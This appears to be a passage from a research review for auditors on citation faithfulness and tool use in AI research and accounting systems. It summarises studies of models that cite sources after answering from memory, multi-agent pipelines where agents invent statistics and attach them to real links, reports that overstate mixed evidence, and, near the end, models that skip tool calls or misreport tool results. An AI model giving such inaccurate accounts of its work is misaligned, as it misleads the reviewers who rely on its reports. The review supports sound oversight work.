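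Khan and Bhuyan based their main results on passages that the search had retrieved but the model had not cited. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had built from it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often the planted words moved a citation.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
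| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was significantly better than the original model on any dataset, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. This is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on citations, so an agent that answered correctly got the same reward even if it cited the wrong passage.

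The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected an improvement of seven points, but it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points. The agents also had to use five fixed passages, although they were trained to search for themselves, and they might cite differently when they do.

### What the rates mean

Khan and Bhuyan's probe measures how often a planted phrase moves a citation. They describe the result on the Wikipedia questions, roughly one in seven, as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but the share among ordinary citations could be higher or lower. It could be lower because a citation that moved may have been faithful before the phrase was planted. The model had first cited the article about Ledger, for example, and may well have used it. The share could also be higher, since a citation that doesn't move is still unfaithful if the model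 recalled the answer and then cited the best match.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing a passage with the planted words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This explanation is more plausible when the four words contain the whole answer than when they are a fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each explanation applied.

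Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use their sources by changing a date or number in all the retrieved passages. For example, if the Leeds company's report gives a headcount of 412, a tester could change it to 437 and ask again. A model that answers 437 has used the report, while one that still answers 412 has probably relied on memory.

Six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters relied on memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify. The four largest still attached citations to 89–100% of their answers that relied on memory.

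The rates depend a good deal on the size of the change. Abbas and colleagues normally moved dates by 18 to 40 years. With changes of only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for another. The lower figures are probably more relevant to ordinary documents, because a model that rejects an absurd date is arguably showing good judgement. An early version of the test also left the true dates in some passage titles, where the models could read them. Correcting this roughly halved several rates.

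Models relied on memory more often for answers they could also give without any documents. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 13.2% of those answers, compared with 2.9% of the others.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers could not tell which answers came from the model's memory. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but the passages cited in their experiment contained the changed figure and so contradicted the answers. A good checker should have detected this contradiction, so the result mainly shows that those checkers were weak.

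All these experiments on citation faithfulness used open models that are small or more than two years old. They show that post-rationalization can happen, but not how common it is in the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether an auditor needs citation faithfulness

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between sources that support a statement and sources that led the model to produce it. To test a single figure, an auditor mainly needs a source that supports it. If the loan agreement gives £4.2 million, the figure is supported whether the model read the agreement, remembered the amount or guessed it.

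People often work this way too. An experienced accountant may write a rule from memory and look up the paragraph number afterwards, which is usually acceptable as long as the paragraph supports the rule.

Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reviewer who opens the altered passage will find the claim's wording there and be reassured. That might happen to a hurried reviewer, but a careful one would not accept a cartoon's plot summary that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" as evidence of who starred in a film. A reviewer could reject that citation by checking whether the source is reliable and supports the claim, without knowing how the model chose it.

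Faithfulness matters more when the file also describes how someone reached a conclusion. Under AS 1215, an audit file has to show what work the auditors did and what evidence they obtained. Suppose the file states that a model based its conclusion about a lease on clause 14, when the model had produced a typical answer from its training and then found clause 14 to match. The file would misdescribe the work even if the clause supported the conclusion.

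Looking for support after reaching a conclusion is also a poor way to find the contradictory evidence that auditors have to consider. Faithful citations alone would not solve this, because a model can use the page it cites and ignore another that contradicts it.

A figure the model gives from memory can also go out of date, so it may pass a support check one year and be wrong the next. The next check should catch the error, unless the company has cut back on checking because of good results in the first year.

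For most individual claims, a reviewer can do without citation faithfulness if someone checks that the source is sound and supports the claim. An account of how the model reached its conclusion does require citation faithfulness, and no method can yet reliably establish that for a whole report. The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tried compares the model's probabilities with and without the documents. Even when it was most precise, fewer than half of the answers it flagged as coming from memory actually did.

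For a few material claims, an auditor could change the figure in a copy of the source and rerun the system. If the answer changes to match, that is good evidence that the system takes the figure from the document. For other claims, the audit file should describe the citations as sources that support the claims, not as the sources the model used.

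## Citation errors in long research reports

In most experiments on citations, one model receives a few passages and writes a short answer. A deep research system may collect a hundred web pages and divide the work among several agents, so the model that writes the report receives much of its material as other models' summaries. Facts and citations can be lost or altered at each handover.

### From the web page to the report

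Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these held the top three open-source places on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They divide the work in much the same way:

1. A searcher sends a query to a search engine and reduces the pages it finds to extracts or summaries.
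2. A researcher reads this material and writes notes with citations.
3. An orchestrator, which also hands out the research tasks, turns the notes into the final report.

AI-Q adds a planner that drafts an outline. MS-Agent adds a reporter that writes the chapters, which the orchestrator then edits.

Suppose a researcher's note cites the Leeds company's accounts for its £4.2 million bank loan and a trade survey for a one-fifth rise in its industry's borrowing costs. To save space, the orchestrator writes that the company "has a £4.2 million loan at a time of sharply rising borrowing costs" and cites only the accounts. Both claims have sources, but a reviewer who opens the accounts will find support only for the loan.

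*SearchSwarm* (2026) instructs research agents to make every claim in a note stand on its own and to cite a source that states or directly entails it, because the agent that reads the note usually can't see the work behind it. The instructions call an invalid citation "strictly worse than none". This is a good rule for auditors too, since a missing citation is at least visible.

### Which agent makes the errors

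Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 English questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. A language model compared each sentence with what that agent had received, and looked for four kinds of error:

- hallucination: the agent's input does not fully support the sentence
- reliance on uncited input: the only support is material that came without a source
- uncited output: the input had a source, but the agent dropped it
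- insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary sources and lost others

The table shows the share of sampled sentences or extracts with an error.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher (extracts) | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

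Agents that handled one page at a time did best. MS-Agent's searcher summarised single pages with GPT-5 nano, a small model, and made almost no errors. AI-Q's search summaries each covered up to three pages, and most of the sampled sentences had errors. Combining sources seems much harder than summarising one, though the two systems also used different models.

The study then traced each unsupported sentence in the final reports to the agent responsible. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors arose at the orchestrator and only 14.8% at the researcher, even though the researcher made errors far more often. One reason is that the final report uses only some of the notes. Another is that the trace starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator and the invention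 goes undetected. A perfect orchestrator would therefore probably remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations. A developer with the system's log can often restore a lost citation. Hallucinations were a worse problem in TrajectoryKit, which used one small open model throughout. They accounted for 95% of its final errors, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal ID of a note, which means nothing to a reader.

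These figures are approximate. On 50 sentences, the automatic labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

Two of the traced errors show how a false claim can become more convincing on its way to the reader. In one, a search summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and allied countries, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim with links to two real articles, and the orchestrator passed on a shorter version with three links. In the other, a researcher invented a scheduling feature for Google's cloud software and commands for using it. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague phrase about "scheduled bounds" and kept the link to Google's documentation, so an engineer could no longer discover the error by trying the commands.

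Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple repairs on AI-Q, using 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Citation recall, the share of sentences needing support that get it from their citations, rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction. A separate score for report quality hardly changed.

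The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so a five-point gain is encouraging but uncertain. With either repair, about three in ten of those sentences still lacked full support. With the instruction, sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The extracts look more useful to an auditor because they also remove one layer of rewriting between the page and the report.

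### How unsupported claims change as agents repeat them

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026), Cao and Dou studied what happens to claims that are unsupported from the start. They passed each claim, which Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts, through five agents. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence.

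When all five agents in the chain used the same model, 63% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. The share of statements that added unsupported details rose from 21% after the first agent to 31% after the fifth. When each agent used a different model, only 31% of the claims kept their meaning, and 59% of the final statements were unsupported additions. The different models were tested in only one order, so it is unclear whether mixing them caused the difference.

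Cao and Dou then attached to each claim a record of its source, evidence, support status and history. At the end of the chain, 97% of claims kept their meaning with one model and 96% with five, and unsupported additions fell to 2–3%. The improvement may come partly from the format, because the agents received the claim in a separate field and returned it in a similar one, which makes copying easy. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately, and they used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

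An unsupported claim is still unsupported after it has been copied faithfully. The record lets a later agent or reviewer see that nobody found evidence for the claim, but only if the record survives. Mistral 7B, one of the five models in the mixed chain, returned a complete record only 65% of the time.

Hallucination scores can miss this kind of decay. According to Cao and Dou, *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that these scores can improve along a chain of agents while accuracy falls slightly. Perhaps later agents write vaguer text, which leaves a checker fewer claims to flag. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also describes agents that see others repeat an unsupported claim and treat the agreement as evidence. This agreement gives an auditor no independent evidence for the claim.

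### Dead and invented links

A link that doesn't open is the easiest citation error to find. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited on DeepResearch Bench. They used software to request each page and look up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses were dead, and 3–13% were dead and had no archived copy. The researchers classified the latter as hallucinated.

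They call their estimate a lower bound, which is doubtful because the method counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never saved it. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that other choices, such as leaving out sites that blocked their software, lowered the count by more. But in their own audit, 99.7% of 383 blocked addresses led to working sites when retried in a real browser, so leaving them out can have hidden very few invented addresses. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar archive check and more cautiously calls addresses that fail it "likely, rather than definitively, hallucinated".

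The two deep research products together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The higher combined rate mostly reflects Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro product, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's product had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary search models.

Rao and colleagues also built a tool called urlhealth that lets a model check its links and replace bad ones before it finishes. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visits. The results also depend on how well the model uses the tool. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 nano kept proposing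 links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were bad.

Every company that publishes AI-written reports should probably check that the cited pages exist, since this takes little effort and removes an embarrassing kind of error. But the check doesn't show whether a page supports the claim.

The systems in that study are now old, and some newer ones seem to invent few references or none. In August 2026, Romanov, Bax and Niederer published *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, in which they asked seven research agents to find the studies behind a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. Each agent tried five times, and the researchers checked every reference by hand. Edison, a specialist literature agent, invented no references, and neither did the agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude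 Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral 3.5. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 references, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Another 31 of Qwen's references named real papers but had errors in details such as the authors, year or journal.

Access to a search tool probably explains much of the good performance. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), models without web search fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of their responses.

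Omissions were the bigger problem for the better agents. Claude Opus 4.8 found more of the review's 19 studies than any other agent, but still only 53.7% on average. This is a hard case because the topic was narrow, the papers were old and many were behind paywalls. Still, checking every reference in its report would not have revealed the omissions.

### Does more searching weaken the support?

Onweller and colleagues at PwC published their test of 14 models in May 2026. Among the leading models, the share of claims that passed a fact check against the linked page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 48%. The paper reports using 130 questions, but its success rates for producing a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with that number. These rates are possible with 30 questions, so the main results may rest on fewer questions than reported.

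The team also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, more than half of them by the tenth call, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right subject. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models were overloaded with information.

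Part of the fall may come from how the test works. It checks a sentence against each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both, even if the pages together fully support it. A report based on more searches is likely to contain more such sentences. The test also applies a citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some the page was never meant to support, and it fails a claim if the judge is uncertain.

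Shortened pages could also have made the scores too low. The judge of page relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for the fact check. If it applied there too, many correct claims based on text further down long pages would have failed. That would lower all the scores, but it would explain the downward trend only if longer searches led to longer pages or to facts deeper within them.

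Another weakness is that the paper does not give the number of claims behind each figure. A report based on two tool calls can't have many sources, and 11 correct claims out of 14 would give a score of 78.6%. The decline is steady enough in both models to take seriously, but the 42-point drop is a poor guide to how far another system's score would fall.

Other experiments had more mixed results. *LegalCiteTrust*, published in July 2026, tested Chinese legal research reports. Adding a search tool for court cases raised the number of case citations from 4 to 146. The reports had better evidence for their arguments, but their citations became less trustworthy. Adding web search as well halved the case citations to 73 and lowered the evidence score from 0.49 to 0.42.

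The amount of each page the writer sees may matter more than the number of pages. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (July 2026) studied a small research agent. When the agent's writer saw more of each source, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58. When the test was repeated with the correct sources supplied, the share rose from 0.37 to 0.58, so better sources did not help when the writer saw too little of them.

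### Strong conclusions from unopened pages

Some recent agents open few of the pages they cite. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (about 2%). For the rest, the models mostly had only short search snippets. Luna's were typically under 600 characters, so it would often have missed the part of a paper that explains when a result doesn't hold.

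The study measures smoothing, its term for turning mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. One agent searches all the report's cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then rates the conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5. In one extreme case, a report concluded that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data across institutions, although the evidence showed that uneven data still reduced performance.

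Across 65 research questions, the share of conclusions rated 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading, was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates are probably lower, because a human annotator who rated a sample of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the ratings of 3 or more.

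Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, mainly because Gemini did both. But among reports from the same system, the number of documents made practically no difference to overstatement. This is some evidence against a simple overload theory, in which each extra source makes overstatement more likely.

The researchers gave two of the models the full text of the pages they had cited and instructed them to match each conclusion to the strength of the evidence. Together, these changes reduced misleading conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The full text alone reduced them only to 23% and 51%, and the instructions alone to 26% and 44%.

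Citation checks don't measure what a report leaves out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested 16 research agents for coverage on 144 questions, without checking their citations. It looked for about 300 facts per question, drawn from links between Wikipedia articles, and the agents didn't see the list. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8%. Many of the facts would not matter to a particular reader, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that a report lacks 43% of what it needs. But an auditor can't assume that a long report is complete, even when a leading model wrote it.

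### Why more sources can make an audit harder

In the study by Rao and colleagues, Google's deep research product cited an average of 113 web addresses per question. At five minutes a page, a reviewer would need more than nine hours to check them all. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the main effort in checking such a report goes into tracing which passage supports which sentence, what the system ignored and where the sources disagree. They propose measuring this effort as part of a system's performance. Such a measure would be useful because a developer can easily add citations without making any of them quicker to check.

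Keeping a log of the agents' work does not solve the problem by itself. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors that could see the record of how an agent had produced its research claims still missed some of the errors in them. The researchers concluded that the relevant evidence must also be easy to find in the record and hard to confuse with other material.

More sources help when they are independent. If the Leeds company's payroll, its pension provider and its final annual report all give a headcount of 412, the figure is much more reliable than if only one did. But suppose the misprinted draft had reached the press, and a research agent cited 20 news articles that all gave 421. The reviewer would have 20 pages to open, all supporting the wrong figure. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to discover that all 20 articles copied the same draft, which the citation list doesn't show,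 and then check the payroll anyway.

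## Using tools for lookups and calculations

An agent with access to the payroll database could count the Leeds company's employees instead of citing 20 news articles for the headcount. A reviewer then needs to know which parts of the work were done by ordinary software and which by the model.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a manufacturing group keeps its accounts in a database, and someone asks an AI system for the group's 2025 gross margin. Gross margin is revenue minus cost of sales, divided by revenue. The system has one tool that queries the database and another that runs code.

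A developer declares each tool in advance. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a format for the declaration, with a name, a plain description of what the tool does, and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The database tool might be called "run_query" and accept one argument, a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model receives the declaration along with the question, but not the software that runs the tool.

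The model then writes a request instead of an answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. Here the argument is this query:

```
SELECT SUM(revenue), SUM(cost_of_sales)
FROM group_ledger
WHERE delivery_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that software outside the model runs the query. That software then adds the result to the model's input under the same identifier. Here the database returns revenue of £812.4 million and cost of sales of £503.7 million. The model sends a second request with the code (812.4 − 503.7) / 812.4, the code tool returns 0.379985, and the model writes "Gross margin was 38.0% in 2025."

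| Step | In the example | Deterministic or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A developer describes "run_query" and its argument | The developer's judgement, fixed in advance |
| Choice of tool and arguments | The model picks the table, columns and dates | The model's judgement |
| Schema check | Software confirms that the request has the right form | Deterministic |
| Execution and return | The database adds up the rows and returns two totals | Deterministic, if the data stay the same |
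| Formula | The model writes the code for the margin | The model's judgement |
| Arithmetic | The code tool returns 0.379985 | Deterministic |
| Final sentence | The model rounds the figure and describes it | The model's judgement |

The schema check ensures that values have the right format, but they can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that allows the model to produce only tokens that fit the schema. With this setting, a flight-booking tool will receive a passenger count as 2 rather than "two", but the count may not match the number of people travelling. Similarly, a tool that asks for a year will accept 2024 even when the correct year is 2025. A schema also can't prevent the model from skipping a call or misreporting its result.

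### Errors that correct arithmetic does not catch

A database rejects a query that breaks the rules of SQL, so somebody will notice the error. *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes these syntax errors from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. In the table below, the software adds and divides correctly every time.

| Error | What goes wrong | Revenue (£m) | Cost of sales (£m) | Gross margin |
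|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 812.4 | 503.7 | 38.0% |
| Wrong date field | The query uses the invoice date, so it includes goods delivered in January 2026 | 852.4 | 521.7 | 38.8% |
| Mixed units | The query adds a US subsidiary's dollars to pounds without converting them | 832.4 | 518.7 | 37.7% |
| Missing subsidiary | The query omits a business the group bought during the year | 700.0 | 420.0 | 40.0% |
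| Wrong definition | The query counts delivery costs as cost of sales, although the group reports them separately | 812.4 | 544.3 | 33.0% |

None of these margins would look odd to a reader who didn't know the group. Confusing thousands with millions would probably produce an absurd figure that someone would question, but a dollar is close enough in value to a pound for a currency error to go unnoticed.

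Errors in selecting rows seem to be the most common. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) classified 288 semantic errors in queries written by language models and found 129 wrong filters, 44 wrong joins between tables and 31 wrong aggregates, such as a sum in place of an average. People make mistakes too, and the paper estimates from a human audit that the test's reference query was suspect for 17.5% of the questions.

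A query can use the wrong accounting rule and still give the right figure today. Suppose a customer buys goods for £100 in January and gets £20 back in February. Some companies subtract the refund from February's revenue, while others restate January's revenue as £80. A query that follows the wrong rule for the company still gives the right figures as long as there are no refunds.

In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden errors by running queries on small invented ledgers. Two models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, generated the queries from written definitions. Of 192 query-definition pairs, 144 failed, but 63 of those gave the right figure on the current data.

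Some of these pairings tested an old query against a revised definition, so failures were unsurprising. But in the team's pilot study, 62 of 96 queries violated the same definition the model had received. The most common error was returning zero when there were no refunds to subtract. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Models can answer questions about a company's data more accurately when they are given written definitions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that models calculate terms such as "revenue" inconsistently unless a company defines them in one place. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models 100 questions about a retail database. With only the names of the tables and columns, the models answered 45.5–50.5% correctly. A short document explaining the measures and conventions raised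 this to 67.7–68.7%, which still left nearly a third of the answers wrong. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, so an independent test would be useful.

### How much a tool improves accuracy

Some of the largest gains come from tools with the right formula already built in. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes Goodell and colleagues' study of clinical calculations. Purpose-built calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT models. The calculators also did better than a general code tool, perhaps because the model only had to supply the patient's values, not write the formula.

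Tools also help agents look up figures. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents 500 questions, each with a single figure from a company's accounts or forecasts as its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% correctly with access to a financial database and 19.8% with web search alone.

That gap overstates the benefit of the database. Claude's search tool returned only short extracts, and it gave up on 55% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could open whole pages, and the database improved their scores by 18 and 21 points, to about 90%. Kim and Huang also work for Daloopa, which runs the database, and they took the questions and the correct answers from that database.

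The best agent still got 46 questions wrong, and in 29 of them it had asked the database for the wrong period. One of these questions was about revenue for the year to March 2023. The database names financial years after the year in which they start, so the right label was "2022FY", but the agent requested "2023FY" and received a genuine figure for the wrong year. Explaining this convention in the tool's description might have prevented the error.

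### Whether the answer follows from the working

When a model does a calculation itself, its answer may not come from the working it shows, although a reviewer who reads the working will naturally assume that it does. Suppose the working for the gross margin gives cost of sales as 503.7, and the reviewer corrects this to 513.7. The margin should fall from 38.0% to 36.8%, but the model might still write 38.0%.

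*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on 12 open models. Each model wrote an intermediate step and then an answer that followed from it by a fixed rule. In a test on grading chemistry answers, for example, the model filled in a checklist, and the grade was the number of items it had marked as true. In one case the model marked seven items as true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false and had the model complete the grade again, it correctly gave 6.

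The faithfulness gap is how often a model's answer matches its own intermediate step, minus how often the answer matches both that step and an altered version of it. If answers match the original step 80% of the time but match both versions only 60% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points. In those 20% of cases, the answer seemed to follow from the working but did not change correctly with it.

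The researchers then had the model pass its checklist or other intermediate step to a tool that applied the fixed rule. They compared the gap with and without the tool for eight of the models, and with the tool it fell below 3 points in most cases. The table shows averages for all 12 models.

| Test | Intermediate step | Gap without the tool | Correct answers without the tool | Correct answers with the tool |
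|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Checklist for grading a chemistry answer | 18 points | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers about a factual claim | 24 points | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | Query on a table | 7 points | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | Record of each step in a short program | 24 points | 40% | 30% |

The gap should be small with the tool, because the model only has to copy the altered step into a request. Two of the smallest models still struggled with this on the chemistry test, with gaps of 26 and 18 points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports one model's gap without the tool as 41 points in one place and 63 in another. Stronger instructions to trust the altered step were much less effective than the tool.

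The tool did not make the answers more accurate. On TabFact, accuracy fell from 49% to 28%, probably because many of the models' queries were wrong. A model without the tool could ignore its own bad query and read the answer from the table, while a model with the tool got whatever the query returned.

An auditor might still prefer the tool, because a reviewer can trace a wrong answer to a mistake in the query that produced it, but not to written working that didn't produce it. But these were mostly small models, and a company would want a model that writes better queries before relying on them.

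### AUDITFLOW

Companies that file accounts with the SEC tag their figures in a format called XBRL, which records what each figure measures, its period and its unit. This lets software check one figure against others. For example, it could flag a filing that reports total assets of 100 but lists current assets of 60 and other assets of 45, which add up to 105.

*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) describes a system that divides this work between agents and fixed programs. The agents choose which figures and rules to inspect, and the programs retrieve the figures and do the numerical checks. One agent starts from the accounting rules and another from the figures in the filing. Neither can normally finish until it has run three required checks. If they disagree, a third agent sends them back for up to three more rounds, and a fixed formula then combines their reports.

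The test set contains 1,000 errors from 548 filings by 319 companies, all found earlier by an existing rule engine. They are 578 figures with the wrong sign, 351 totals that don't match their components, and 71 totals that don't match a breakdown, such as one by region. An answer counts as correct only if it gives both the figure in the filing and the figure that should have been there. The results in the table use Claude Sonnet 4.6, except those for the programs alone, which use no model.

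| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model with the filing but no tools | 1.7% |
| Retrieval from a graph | 46.8% |
| Herculean, an earlier financial agent system | 65.9% |
| One agent with all of AUDITFLOW's tools | 68.6% |
| AUDITFLOW's checking programs alone | 86.7% |
| AUDITFLOW | 87.7% |

The fixed programs account for nearly all of the accuracy. The agents corrected 11 of the programs' answers and changed one from right to wrong. With three of the other five models, the full system did worse than the programs alone, and with Qwen3.6-27B its accuracy fell to 78.0%. On a sample of 300 cases, removing the checking programs reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 62.0% with Sonnet and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The model without tools did so badly partly because 87% of its outputs failed the format check.

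The test's biggest weakness is that it can't measure false alarms, because every case in it is a real error. The programs alone scored 58.8% with a narrower version of the sign check, which exempted a large group of items because some of them, such as accumulated losses, can properly be negative. Extending the check to those items raised the score to 86.7%, but the extended check may also flag correct figures in other filings.

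The programs can also miss errors or introduce them. If a component of a total is missing, the program skips that comparison and can still return "ok". When it looks up a figure, it takes the first match for the item and period without comparing units, so it could make the same mixed-units error as the query for gross margin. The system was weakest on breakdowns, answering 59–66% correctly depending on the model.

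Newer models need less help from AUDITFLOW's programs. Wang and colleagues tested four coding agents on 100 harder cases and let them write their own code to read the filings. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 answered 83% correctly without the programs and 91% with them. Codex with GPT-6 Astra went from 85% to 93%. Neither solved any of the seven breakdown cases, with or without the programs.

### Repeating the calculation and reviewing the query

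If the manufacturing group keeps the query, the code and a copy of the data, an auditor can rerun the query and code on that data and should get 812.4, 503.7 and 38.0%. Auditors call this reperformance. They can't do it for a figure that a model wrote from memory, because there is no procedure to repeat.

The group has to save the query as well as the question, because the model may write a different query next time. Zhu and colleagues had their two models write each query three times with some randomness. In 65 of 144 comparisons with a definition, the three versions did not all get the same verdict.

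Reperformance also repeats any mistake in the query. If the query omits a subsidiary, the auditor will get 40.0% every time, and even a cryptographic proof that the database returned those totals would not reveal the omission. Someone who knows the group has to check that the query matches the group's definition of gross margin and covers the right companies, dates and currencies.

Invented ledgers can help with this review. In the main test by Zhu and colleagues, running each query on eight small ledgers exposed 137 of the 144 failures and rejected none of the 36 that had passed the full set. Asking a language model to review the queries worked much less well. In the pilot, one model with a simple prompt rejected 29 of the 33 queries that had passed. More careful prompts reduced its false alarms, but it then missed about a third of the faulty queries.

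For figures that a company reports regularly, it makes more sense to review a query once and turn it into a tool. The model could then call a "gross_margin" tool and supply only the year, while the approved query sets the subsidiaries, currencies and definition. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend running an approved definition when one covers the request, rather than asking a model to work it out again. An auditor could test the tool as one of the company's controls, but would still have to confirm that the model chose the right measure and year. If no approved query covers a question, the model has to write a new one, and someone who knows the accounts should read it before the company publishes a material figure based on it.

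## When tools fail or models misreport their results

The manufacturing group's gross margin of 38.0% was right because the model queried the database, the database returned the correct totals, and the model reported the result accurately. Any of these steps can fail, and the table lists the possible failures in the order they occur.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The model never makes the call | It writes "36.2%" from memory without querying the database |
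| The call is invalid | It asks for a column called "turnover", which the table doesn't have |
| The tool returns nothing usable | The database returns "[REDACTED]" in place of cost of sales |
| The model ignores the result | The calculation gives 38.0%, but the model writes "36.2%" |
| The model adds details | It writes "38.0%, up from 36.2%" without looking up the previous year |
| The model trusts a wrong result | The database returns half the rows, and the model treats them as the whole year |

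The finished report may show no sign of any of these, because the model can still write a plausible percentage.

### Calls that the model never makes

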